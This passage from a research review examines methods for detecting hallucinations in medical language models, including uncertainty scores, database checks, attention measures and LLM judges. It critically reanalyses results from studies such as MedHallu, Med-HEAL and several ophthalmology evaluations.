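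Token probabilities, here combined over all the sampled answers, also caught some errors that semantic entropy missed, since a model can give the same wrong answer each time while assigning its tokens modest probabilities. But among the wrong answers that fell into one group, 21% to 56% looked more certain by this measure than a typical right answer.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines semantic entropy with a small classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The classifier can in principle learn to recognise errors that a model makes consistently, because its training does not depend on disagreement between answers. But someone has to mark the training answers, and the classifier may do worse on new kinds of question, as a trained classifier did in the study by Farquhar and colleagues.

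### CHECK: uncertainty combined with a database

A database can catch an error that a model makes consistently, if it contains the right answer. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) describes CHECK, which combines a database of clinical trials with a classifier that looks for signs of uncertainty.

To build the database, the team had Llama 3.3 turn the official records of about 68,000 trials into structured summaries. When a model answers a question about a trial, another copy of Llama 3.3 acts as judge. It decides separately whether the database supports the answer and whether the database contradicts it, which gives four possible results:

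| | Not contradicted | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Fact | Judgement error |
| Not supported | Coverage gap | Hallucination |

The classifier does not use the database. Instead, five open models process the finished answer and compute the probability that each would have given to every token. Software then measures how uncertain each model is and how far the models disagree. For disagreement it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' probabilities, P and Q:

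D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose only two tokens are possible. If both models give the first one a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0. If one model gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the divergence is 1.76 nats. This comparison can expose an error that one model repeats with confidence, if the other models have not learned the same error. That condition is less certain to hold when the models are related, and at least three of the five are versions of Llama.

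If the database and the classifier agree, the system accepts their verdict. If the database contradicts an answer that the classifier accepts, the model may have learned something false in training, and the system sends the answer to a person. If the database lacks the relevant information, the classifier gives a provisional verdict for a person to confirm.

In the best-known result, the hallucination rate fell from 31% to 0.3%. Llama 3.3 answered 15 questions about each of 100 trials, with three different amounts of information.

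| Information in the prompt | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judgement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the trial | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Full official record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Summary from the database | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on having the database. The model had to guess the trial's design and results when it had only a title, but it could copy the answers from the summary, and the judge then compared them with the same database. These figures do not involve the classifier. Supplying the official record without any summaries had already reduced the rate to 3.6%.

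The 0.3% therefore measures how faithfully Llama 3.3 repeated a summary, not its medical accuracy. Llama 3.3 also wrote the summaries and judged the answers, so it could introduce a mistake in a summary, repeat it in an answer, and then judge it to be correct. The result gives no reason to expect a rate near 0.3% for questions that the database doesn't cover.

The classifier is more relevant to such questions. It had an AUROC of 0.95 on the trial questions, but this may partly reflect how the team chose its training data. Most of the factual examples were from answers written with a summary, and most of the hallucinated ones were from answers written with only a title. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise answers written with little information, whether or not they were true.

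It also reached 0.96 on descriptions of diseases, half of which GPT-4o had deliberately falsified, so it had learned more than the difference between titles and summaries. But deliberate falsifications can be easy to detect. In a similar test on health conversations, GPT-4o correctly classified 96.2% of the texts when simply asked whether each contained a hallucination. Versions of the classifier built for that test reached 97.7% and 98.4%.

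GPT-4o answered 87.7% of MedQA questions correctly at first and 90.9% when it reasoned step by step. The team then used the classifier's scores to select the most suspect 40% of questions, had GPT-4o answer each one twelve times, and took the majority answer, which raised overall accuracy to 92.1%. According to the abstract, CHECK improved accuracy by 5 percentage points, but step-by-step reasoning accounts for 3.2 of the 4.4 points gained, and repeating the suspect questions for only 1.2.

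### Using entropy to escalate answers

A system can also use uncertainty to decide which answers need more work before anyone sees them. *Agentic Hallucination Risk Scoring for Medical LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Kapadia and Masum, 2026) describes a system in which a medical-domain model answers first and software computes five uncertainty signals. If the signals that govern escalation exceed a threshold, the system passes the answer to a GPT model, which adds clinical knowledge. The remaining signals guide what the GPT model adds. Users can lower the threshold to escalate more answers, at a higher cost.

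Kapadia and Masum tested the system on three sets of biomedical research questions. They report that safety increased by up to 38% at the most sensitive threshold. No setting made the results worse, because the system goes back to the original answer when necessary. The 38% is the best result among several settings, so it is a poor estimate of the average benefit.

Of the signals tested, entropy best separated escalated answers from the others on all three sets. This result alone does not show that entropy finds errors. If entropy helps to decide which answers to escalate, the escalated answers will have higher entropy whether or not they are wrong. Researchers would need to compare the entropy of right and wrong answers, as Penny-Dimri and colleagues did.

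### CEBaG: one answer, scored with and without the image

Generating ten answers and comparing their meanings takes time, which matters if a clinician is waiting. For questions about medical images, Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, propose a method called CEBaG that needs only one answer. The model generates the answer, then computes the probability of each of its tokens twice, once with the image and once without it. These two extra computations are much cheaper than generating new answers. The score is:

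CEBaG = σ × (1 + |G|/L)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities with the image, L is the number of tokens, and G is the change in the log-probability of the whole answer when the model receives the image. A high σ means the model gave some tokens a much higher probability than others, which is typical of an answer in which the grammatical words are easy to predict but the finding is a guess.

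Suppose an answer has four tokens, with log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.2, −2.0 and −0.1. Their standard deviation, σ, is 0.81. If the total log-probability is −2.4 with the image and −3.2 without it, G is 0.8 and |G|/L is 0.2, so the score is 0.81 × (1 + 0.2), or 0.97. An answer with log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.2 and the same G would score only 0.06. If an answer is a single token, such as "yes", σ and the score are both zero, even if the answer is wrong.

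Asadi and colleagues tested four medical models on questions about radiology and pathology images, in 16 combinations. CEBaG had an average AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.574 for semantic entropy and 0.596 for a version that also uses altered copies of the image. It did best in 13 of the 16 combinations, though its scores ranged from 0.575 to 0.820. Average token probability scored 0.513, no better than guessing. For one model it fell as low as 0.305, meaning wrong answers usually had higher probabilities than right ones.

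Comparing the answer with and without the image adds little to CEBaG's performance. Using σ alone gave an average of 0.670, less than 0.01 below the full score. The explanation for including this comparison is also inconsistent. Asadi and colleagues start from the observation that hallucinated answers depend only weakly on the image, but their formula makes an answer more suspect the more the image changes its probability, even if the image raises it. In their tests, a larger change was a weak sign of error, with an AUROC of 0.590 on its own.

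### MAGIC: where the model's attention goes

*MAGIC* (Acharya, Oli and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model's internal attention weights. When the model computes the next token, these weights control how much each earlier token contributes. The model also receives the image as tokens, so researchers can see how the weight is spread over the image and, separately, over the words of the question.

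Acharya and colleagues measure this spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For N weights sorted from smallest to largest:

Gini = 2 × Σ(i × xᵢ) / (N × Σxᵢ) − (N + 1)/N

If four image tokens get equal weights, the coefficient is 0. If one token gets all the weight, it is 0.75, the maximum for four tokens. In hallucinated answers, attention to the words tended to be more concentrated and attention to the image more diffuse. But in one of the two models tested, two of the five image measurements that best separated hallucinated answers from the rest showed the opposite.

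A model computes attention many times in parallel for each token, so MAGIC produces a long list of coefficients for each answer. A simple classifier then learns from labelled examples which combinations of coefficients are associated with hallucination. Its AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.89 across two medical models and three sets of questions. It beat four other attention-based methods in five of the six pairings of model and question set, by at most 0.016 in AUROC.

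Both studies tested MedGemma and LLaVA-Med on two of the same question sets. Their results are only roughly comparable, because Asadi and colleagues used just 1,000 of the PathVQA test questions and Acharya and colleagues used all of them.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | CEBaG | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B, radiology (VQA-RAD) | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| MedGemma 4B, pathology (PathVQA) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
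| LLaVA-Med 7B, radiology (VQA-RAD) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B, pathology (PathVQA) | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

MAGIC scored highest, but it had the advantage of a classifier trained on thousands of labelled answers from the same collections as the test questions, whereas CEBaG needs no training. Nobody has shown that MAGIC works on images from a different hospital without new training.

The labels are a weakness in both studies. A language model called GREEN, rather than a clinician, compared each answer with a reference, and anything short of a perfect score counted as a hallucination, so an answer could be labeled a hallucination for being incomplete. GREEN was also used to grade answers about pathology slides, although it was built for radiology reports.

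The two methods also need different access to the model. CEBaG needs the probability of every token in a given answer, both with the image and without it. MAGIC needs the attention weights, which are available for open models such as MedGemma but not through the usual interfaces to commercial ones. Even token probabilities can be hard to get. When Pawar and colleagues requested the five most probable candidates at each step, GPT-5.4's interface returned only one. A hospital that uses a commercial chatbot may therefore have to rely on repeated answers and discrete semantic entropy, which needs only the text.

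## Using language models to judge medical answers

A language model can also grade another model's answers directly. Many studies do this because it is much cheaper than paying clinicians. For example, Gemini graded the medical chatbots in OpenAI's store, and GPT-4o graded most of the obstetrics answers in the test of semantic entropy. The grading model's mistakes affect the error rates that such studies report.

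### What a judge receives and returns

A model judge is usually an ordinary LLM with a special prompt. The prompt contains the question, the answer, a definition of hallucination or a list of criteria, and instructions for formatting the verdict. *MedHallu* uses a prompt that tells the judge to return a single digit, 0 for a factual answer and 1 for a hallucinated one.

Other judges also explain their verdicts. In *MHB*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted traps in medical conversations and in questions about case reports. One report described a 45-year-old man with blood in his urine, and the question asked for his tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, received the report, the question, the answer and three criteria: do not accept CRHI as a standard index, do not invent values for it, and discuss kidney function. An answer that meets two of the three gets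 a hallucination rate of 0.33, even if its only failure is not discussing kidney function, so the rate can count an omission as a hallucination.

Sixty doctors helped check the traps and criteria, but not the judge's verdicts. Lu and colleagues describe the judge's temperature of 0.5 as deterministic, but at that setting its verdict on the same answer can vary.

The judge may also receive a trusted source, such as a reference answer, a research abstract or a patient's record. This makes its task closer to reading comprehension, but its verdict then depends on the quality of the source. A judge without a source can only use what it learned in training, so it may accept a falsehood that it would have generated itself. Claim-by-claim verification also gives a model a source, but checks each statement separately.

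### MedHallu: false answers written to deceive

MedHallu tests judges on 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, a collection based on research abstracts. Experts labelled 1,000 of these, and the other 9,000 came from an artificially generated part of the collection. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B, an open general model, each question, its abstract and the correct answer, and told it to write a plausible false answer about as long as the correct one.

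Three smaller models then received the true and false answers side by side, without the abstract, and each selected one as correct. The software labelled a false answer easy if one model chose it, medium if two did and hard if all three did. If no model chose it, or if it meant the same as the true answer, the software requested a new one. After repeated failures, it kept the false answer most similar to the true answer and labelled it easy.

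The generating model sorted its answers into four types of error, labelling 76% as misreadings of the question, 12% as incomplete, 11% as giving a wrong biological mechanism and 0.5% as inventing evidence. These labels are doubtful. One answer labelled a misreading addresses the question directly but reverses the finding, stating that routine blood tests can distinguish two kinds of liver inflammation when the study found they could not.

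In the main test, the judge model receives one answer at a time and labels it as false or not false. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of answers labeled false that are false) with recall (the share of false answers that are labeled false).

The table shows nine of the 14 judges. The two percentage columns were calculated from the published F1 and precision, assuming that half of the answers were false.

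| Judge | F1, all answers | F1, hard answers | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | F1, all answers, with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.625 | 75% | 29% | 0.877 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.446 | 50% | 15% | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.619 | 0.483 | 56% | 25% | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.522 | 0.372 | 39% | 10% | 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.606 | 0.556 | 78% | 80% | 0.676 |
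| UltraMedical 8B (medical) | 0.619 | 0.524 | 59% | 31% | 0.773 |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 0.570 | 0.525 | 63% | 59% | 0.648 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (medical) | 0.484 | 0.483 | 48% | 50% | 0.424 |
| Med42 8B (medical) | 0.416 | 0.264 | 28% | 6% | 0.797 |

F1 is a misleading way to rank these judges because it rewards frequent flagging. A judge that flagged every answer would score 0.667. Only GPT-4o beats that score on the full set, and no judge beats it on the hard answers. Qwen2.5 3B has the second-highest F1 on the hard answers, even though overall it flags true answers as often as false ones.

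*MedHallu* concludes that general models are better judges overall than medical ones. Without GPT-4o, the general judges average 0.554 on the full set and the medical judges average 0.522. (The paper gives 0.533 for the general judges, which does not match its own rows.) On the hard answers, the medical judges are slightly ahead, with 0.449 to 0.432. But three of the general judges had also sorted the answers by difficulty, and the hard answers are by definition the ones that fooled them. Without those three, the general judges also average 0.449 on the hard answers.

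The fairest comparison for UltraMedical is with Llama 3.1, the model that was medically tuned to make it. UltraMedical flags 20 percentage points more of the false answers, but also about 20 points more of the true ones. Medical tuning seems to have made the judge more likely to flag any answer without making it better at telling true from false.

### Supplying the abstract and allowing "not sure"

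Giving the judges the research abstract helped far more than choosing a different model of similar size. GPT-4o's F1 on hard answers rose from 0.625 to 0.811. *MedHallu* states that every model improved, but OpenBioLLM's score fell. The gains are probably larger than a real system would achieve, because each judge received the exact abstract its question came from. A real system has to find the right passage first, and in the MedExpert test a search of 30 million passages often failed to find evidence against false claims.

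In another test, judges could answer "not sure". GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but it gave a verdict on only 34% of the answers. Qwen2.5 14B's F1 rose from 0.619 to 0.762, with verdicts on 28%. A clinic using either judge would have to check about two-thirds of the answers some other way. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM almost never answered "not sure", although their verdicts were little better than guesses.

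With the abstract, GPT-4o gave a verdict on 95% of the answers, so its earlier "not sure" responses were mostly due to missing information. Its F1 was then 0.849, slightly lower than without the "not sure" option.

### Why falsehoods close to the truth are hardest to catch

To study what makes a false answer convincing, the team generated 50 false answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Within each group, either nearly all the answers fooled the models or nearly none did, so content mattered more than wording. The groups that fooled the models were closer in meaning to the true answer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.715 compared with 0.696 for the others. This difference is statistically reliable but small, so similarity explains only part of why some false answers fooled the models.

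One question was whether small, well-differentiated liver cancers (whose cells still look fairly normal) are early cancers. The study concluded that they are not, because patients with these tumours survived free of disease no longer than others. The models accepted false answers that called the tumours early because they were small and less often had a fibrous capsule. They rejected answers that gave a "high histological grade" as the reason. A high grade normally means that the cells look very abnormal, so this answer contradicts itself, and a judge can detect the contradiction without access to the study.

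A language model judging an answer without a source can catch one that contradicts itself or common medical knowledge. A false answer can avoid both problems if it uses the right terms, gives a sensible explanation, and misstates only what one study found. To catch that error, the judge must either have learned the study's finding or have the abstract in its prompt.

Some falsehoods that are close to the truth are also hard to detect because they match older medical teaching. One question asks whether vision loss from amblyopia (lazy eye) is permanent. According to the study, older patients who lose sight in their good eye can recover some vision in the weaker one. The false answer is that the loss is permanent unless treated in childhood. Doctors long believed this, so a judge that accepts the answer is repeating a common view.

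### MedHalu: experts, lay people and models

*MEDHALU*, by Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, uses a different dataset with a similar name. It contains 2,077 answers to health questions, and about three-quarters of the answers are deliberately false. Medical experts wrote more than half of the questions, based on articles from a health website. Many others came from members of the public, including an airport worker with shingles who asked when it would be safe to return to work.

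GPT-3.5 wrote the false answers, which are of three types:

| Type | Question | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the question | What damage would hydrogen peroxide drops do to a broken ear drum? | Be careful, because hydrogen peroxide can damage you. |
| Conflict within the answer | Which foods cause most allergies? | Fresh fruit and vegetables, but eating fresh fruit reduces the risk. |
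| Conflict with facts | What causes pneumonia? | Mainly long exposure to cold. |

The first answer is vague rather than false, so this dataset counts some irrelevant answers as hallucinations.

Thirty people with medical training and 30 without judged a sample of 500 answers. The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 for spotting false answers and the F1 for spotting true ones. Flagging every answer as false would score about 0.43.

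| Judge | HealthQA (written by experts) | LiveQA (from the public) | MedicationQA (from the public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Lay people | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The experts did best on all three sets, and GPT-4 beat lay people only on LiveQA. Unlike the models, the experts could consult sources such as the NHS website.

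GPT-4 was weakest at judging answers that conflicted with the question, possibly because of the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues define this error as a departure from the question, but they asked GPT-4 to look for departures from the correct answer, without including that answer in the prompt.

The labels are also less certain than they seem. Agarwal and colleagues report that experts agreed with the intended labels almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.83. To reach that kappa, the experts would have to match at least 85% of the labels. Yet when they were tested as detectors against the same kind of label, their accuracy was 81%, 59% and 73% on the three sets. These results are hard to reconcile, because the paper seems to describe the same 30 experts and 500 answers for both. If the lower figures are right, either the experts missed many errors or GPT-3.5 often failed to write a false answer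 when told to.

When the researchers added an expert's reasoning to the prompt, GPT-4's macro-F1 rose by 5 to 7 points. But an expert had already judged each answer, so this method saves no expert time on new answers. Reusing the reasoning to judge similar answers might save time, but the researchers did not test that.

### Med-HEAL: a judge checked by medical students

Both datasets consist mainly of errors that a model was asked to make. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) collected spontaneous errors instead. They had BioMistral answer 962 questions about patients' hospital discharge notes. GPT-4o then compared each answer with a reference answer that clinicians had verified, and marked 348 (36%) as wrong. BioMistral was right on 74% of questions that involved one note, but on 39% of those that involved three.

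Three medical students checked 100 of the verdicts. GPT-4o agreed with the students' majority view on 94, while the individual students agreed with it on 89, 87 and 80. The students often disagreed with one another (kappa 0.287), mainly because the first-year student marked more strictly.

The 94% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the students accepted 87 of the 100 answers and a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. GPT-4o accepted 2 of the 13 answers that the students rejected. Because 13 is a small sample, this result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 2% to 45%. The makeup of the full sample is also unclear, because Liao and colleagues say they chose the 100 answers so that GPT-4o had rejected 37 of them, but their table of results shows 15 rejections.

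GPT-4o can also judge an answer correctly for a bad reason. One patient had a broken thigh bone caused by the drug Fosamax, and surgeons replaced the hip. BioMistral attributed the fracture to a fall and described an operation to insert a nail. GPT-4o correctly rejected this answer, but in its explanation it criticised the spelling of the drug's name in the reference answer and mentioned nailing as a typical treatment. Anyone who used this explanation to correct the answer would leave the error in place.

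Liao and colleagues then tested self-critique, in which a model judges and corrects its own answer:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It looks for the most important error in its answer. If it finds none, the answer stands.
3. If it finds one, it writes a new answer, guided by the error and an example from a similar case.
4. It checks the new answer and goes back to the original if the new one seems worse.

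GPT-4o marked the results. The table shows its marks and the published figures after a statistical correction for its mistakes.

| Model | Marked correct, before → after | With correction, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 53.8% → 50.8% | 48.1% → 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76.9% → 81.9% | 76.9% → 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1% → 90.1% | 92.1% → 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% → 92.6% | 91.6% → 92.8% |
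| Qwen3 8B | 92.4% → 93.4% | 96.3% → 98.0% |

The correction uses the share of right answers that the judge accepts (95.4%) and the share of wrong answers that it accepts (15.4%):

true accuracy = (share marked correct − 0.154) / (0.954 − 0.154)

Applying this formula to DeepSeek's 81.9% gives 83.1%, not 85.9%. The other corrected figures after self-critique don't follow from the formula either, and BioMistral's score goes up in one column and down in the other. The 15.4% is also based on only 13 answers. The uncorrected marks are therefore a better guide, and they suggest gains of 1 to 5 points for the four general models and none for BioMistral.

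BioMistral failed to identify its own mistakes and often generated unrelated biomedical text, and long notes left little room in its prompt for instructions. Self-critique took about three times as long as generating a single answer. Part of the gain from self-critique may come from the format of the new answer, because the prompt asked for two or three sentences based strictly on the notes.

### Newer judges compared with doctors

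These studies tested older models as judges. Newer ones can come close to doctors when marking short answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten doctors and nine models mark answers to questions from German medical flashcards. On 200 questions that all ten doctors marked, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the doctors' consensus at a kappa of 0.694, while single doctors agreed with the consensus of the other nine at an average kappa of 0.709.

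The language models used as judges rarely left an answer undecided. Seven of the nine declined to mark at most 0.5% of answers overall, and Gemini 3 Flash marked every one. Doctors typically declined to mark 2.7% of the easiest answers and 13.7% of the hardest. If a clinic used one of these seven models and sent only the undecided cases to a doctor, it would send almost none.

Longer answers are harder to mark. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with doctors as judges on five sets of clinical cases. On three sets, the best of the three models agreed with doctors as closely as doctors agreed with each other, but no single model did so on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, the doctors and Gemini both gave the same responses an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave them 59% and Claude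 57%. Changing the judge could therefore move a model's score by 17 points. These scores measure the quality of clinical reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about detecting hallucinations.

A judge can agree with doctors on most criteria and still be too lenient. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 criteria that doctors had marked as met or not met. Most were met, so a judge that always answered "met" would score well. The team therefore also measured how often each judge recognised the unmet criteria. Stronger models were not always better judges, since the share of criteria GPT-5 marked as met was nearly 19 percentage points lower than the doctors' share.

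### Shared blind spots

Critics object that a judge trained on much the same text as the model it judges may have learned the same falsehoods. Each of the hard answers in MedHallu fooled three models from different companies, which shows that this can happen.

High agreement between language-model judges doesn't rule out shared mistakes. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), a study of hidden markers in machine-written medical text, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted invented medical terms and real terms used wrongly. For invented terms, the models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, while agreement with a doctor was 0.75. For real terms used wrongly, the figures were 0.50 and 0.42. The study takes the agreement between the models as confirmation that they detect the same real errors, but they could also share mistakes that the doctor did not make.

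Combining several judges has helped little. Philipp and colleagues' best panel of five models had a kappa of 0.695, almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another study in which panels of judges brought only limited improvement. It also reports that the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion. Checking answers against a trusted source is a better remedy for errors that the judges share, because the source can contradict something they have all learned.

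A judge might also favour its own answers. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than judges from other model families did. But a judge that is lenient to every model would show the same pattern, so the researchers would have to check whether each judge is more lenient to its own answers than to other models' answers. Buckley and colleagues looked for self-preference in their three newer judges and found no systematic effect. Using a judge from another company is still a simple precaution. Lu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to judge six models including itself, and it ranked third.

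### Preference for fluent or long answers

A confident, detailed answer might persuade a judge as it persuades a reader. The scoring method can also favor longer answers. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, a judge considers each criterion separately, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, as Farrow and colleagues explain. A longer answer has more chances to earn points, though it can lose some if the criteria include penalties.

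There is little evidence of this bias in medical judges. MedHallu can't be used to test for it, because its false answers are about as long as the true ones. Buckley and colleagues tested PrecepTron, a judge they trained on doctors' scores, for a related bias toward the style of answers written by models. They removed such answers from its training data for one task and found no sign that it had learned to reward their style. A more direct test would add true but unnecessary sentences to an answer and check whether its score changed.

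### Sensitivity to the prompt

Small changes to a judge's instructions can change what it measures. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on 900 human-labelled answers to general questions. They used one prompt to ask whether the reference answer supported everything in the model's answer, and another to ask whether the model's answer was factually correct.

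The first prompt tests faithfulness to the reference and the second tests factuality, so their verdicts differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks. If the reference states that patients should use latanoprost once a day and the model answers "once a day, in the evening", a judge given the first prompt counts "in the evening" as a hallucination. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking about factual correctness brought the verdicts closer to the human labels and reduced false alarms. The first prompt is still the right one for checking a summary of a patient's record.

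Showing the judge examples of correct marking does not reliably improve its agreement with doctors. Buckley and colleagues gave an open model, Qwen3-32B, five responses that doctors had scored, and its agreement with doctors on one set of cases fell from 76% to 67%. Training the same model on 2 to 46 cases per task raised agreement on all five sets by 4 to 15 points. The resulting judge, PrecepTron, can run on a hospital's own computers. However, it reproduces the habits of the doctors who supplied the training scores, so if they scored leniently, its scores will also be lenient.

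### Artificial errors and real ones

Liao and colleagues argue that errors written on request may differ from those that models make when answering real questions. The mix of error types can also differ. Only 0.5% of MedHallu's false answers are labelled as invented evidence, whereas most of the unconfirmed errors that Ye and colleagues detected in Meditron's discharge summaries were invented facts. The two sets of categories are not identical, but a judge could do well on MedHallu without recognising much invented evidence.

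A judge's score on one set of errors also doesn't reliably predict its score on another, even for recent models. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on five sets of answer pairs, each pair containing a true and a hallucinated answer about the same medical case. GPT-5.6 classified both answers correctly in 95.0%, 94.4%, 77.1%, 49.6% and 11.7% of the pairs in the five sets. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so on the last set GPT-5.6 probably gave both answers the same label in most pairs. Smaller models improved after being trained specifically for this task.

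A practical advantage of artificial errors is that researchers know where most of them are without paying experts to find them. Liao and colleagues left most of the work of identifying spontaneous errors to GPT-4o, so their collection omits any errors that GPT-4o missed, and a judge tested on it will not be penalized for missing the same kind.

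## Catching errors in ophthalmology, radiology, oncology and drug advice

How well people can catch a model's errors depends partly on what they can check its answers against, which differs between specialties. Ophthalmologists can use exam answer keys and images of the eye, while radiologists have the scan and often a colleague's report on it. Oncologists can consult treatment guidelines, and drug advice can be checked against regulators' lists of withdrawn products.

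### Ophthalmology: answers and explanations

Software can check a model's choices on an examination against the official answers, but marking its explanations takes an expert. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) assessed both in *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*. In April and May 2024 they gave ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 120 text questions from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's question bank, 12 on each of ten subjects. ChatGPT-4 answered 82.5% correctly and Gemini 49.2%, compared with an average of 73% for doctors who use the bank.

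Three ophthalmologists then read each model's explanations for 50 of the questions and voted independently on their faults.

| Fault | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Any incorrect reasoning | 42.7% | 58.0% |
| Inappropriate content, such as a false statement or unsuitable procedure | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| Missing content | 42.7% | 30.0% |
| Possible harm | 36.7% | 44.0% |
| Advice that ignores the patient's age, sex or other conditions | 0.7% | 0.7% |

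ChatGPT-4 chose the wrong option 17.5% of the time, but received votes for incorrect reasoning more than twice as often. In one case, a model correctly diagnosed capsular contraction syndrome, in which the capsule around an artificial lens shrinks, but then equated it with clouding of the capsule. This answer would get full marks on an exam, but the error could lead a doctor to use a laser treatment that makes the problem worse.

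The percentages are shares of votes, 150 for each model, although the paper often treats them as shares of answers. For ChatGPT-4, 55 of the 150 votes (36.7%) were for possible harm. Depending on how those votes were distributed across its 50 answers, at least two of the three doctors could have seen a risk of harm in as few as 3 answers or as many as 27.

One of the paper's examples of incorrect reasoning seems to be a mistake by the graders. A model wrote that a thin cornea makes eye pressure readings too low, which leads to underestimating the true pressure. Chen and colleagues say the right word was "overestimation", but a reading that is too low underestimates the true pressure.

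ChatGPT-4's answers had missing content significantly more often than Gemini's, the only fault on which the two models differed reliably. This is probably because the doctors were to record missing content only when the model had chosen the right option, which ChatGPT-4 did far more often. If both models were as accurate on these 50 questions as on all 120, about 52% of ChatGPT-4's correct answers and 61% of Gemini's would have missing content.

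Some of the possible harm came from applying sound knowledge to the wrong diagnosis. ChatGPT-4 mistook an infection inside the eye after surgery for ordinary inflammation and recommended injecting a steroid instead of antibiotics, which could blind the patient. A checker that only confirmed that steroids treat inflammation would miss the error. It would have to compare the diagnosis with the patient's symptoms.

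Gemini would have been a poor check on ChatGPT-4. The published odds ratio of 3.84 implies that Gemini answered correctly on 54 of the 99 questions that ChatGPT-4 got right, but on only 5 of the 21 that it got wrong. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

### Ophthalmology: patients' questions

Patients' questions have no official answers, so specialists usually judge the models' responses. In March 2025, Huang, Wang and colleagues asked five models 31 common questions in Chinese for *Comparative performance of large language models for patient-initiated ophthalmology consultations* (2025). Two retina specialists rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales. Their total scores agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives the median ratings on three of the scales.

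| Model | Accuracy | Safety | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Doubao | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Wenxin Yiyan 4.0 Turbo | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The abstract describes Doubao and Wenxin Yiyan as having significant safety deficiencies and recommends DeepSeek-V3 for the public. But DeepSeek-V3 had the same median safety score as those two and scored significantly lower on safety than ChatGPT-4o, which the accuracy ratings alone don't show.

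The safety scale may partly measure omissions. The two models rated safest, ChatGPT-4o and Qwen, often advised patients to see a doctor.

Medians also hide rare errors. Up to a quarter of the accuracy ratings for ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could be below 4 without changing the published figures. Huang and colleagues did not count false statements separately.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 39 models on *OphthBench*, a larger Chinese test with 591 questions, including some on medication safety. They rescaled the results so that the best score on each task became 90. The top model's overall score of 87 is therefore not the percentage of questions it answered correctly, and readers can't work out an error rate from it.

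Luo, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a more useful way to grade harm when they evaluated ChatZOC, an early Chinese system that combined a fine-tuned model with retrieval. In *Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Ophthalmology*, reviewers recorded how likely an answer was to cause harm (low, medium or high) and, separately, how bad the harm would be (none, moderate or severe). This distinguishes a small chance of blindness from a high chance of mild irritation, which a single safety rating might treat alike.

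ChatZOC's answers were free of wrong or inappropriate content 74.8% of the time, compared with 32.0% for its base model and 74.2% for GPT-4. Its wording overlapped much more with the reference answers than GPT-4's did (0.86 compared with 0.51). Yet reviewers ranked the two about equally, which is another reason to distrust word overlap as a measure of answer quality.

### How ophthalmology studies count errors

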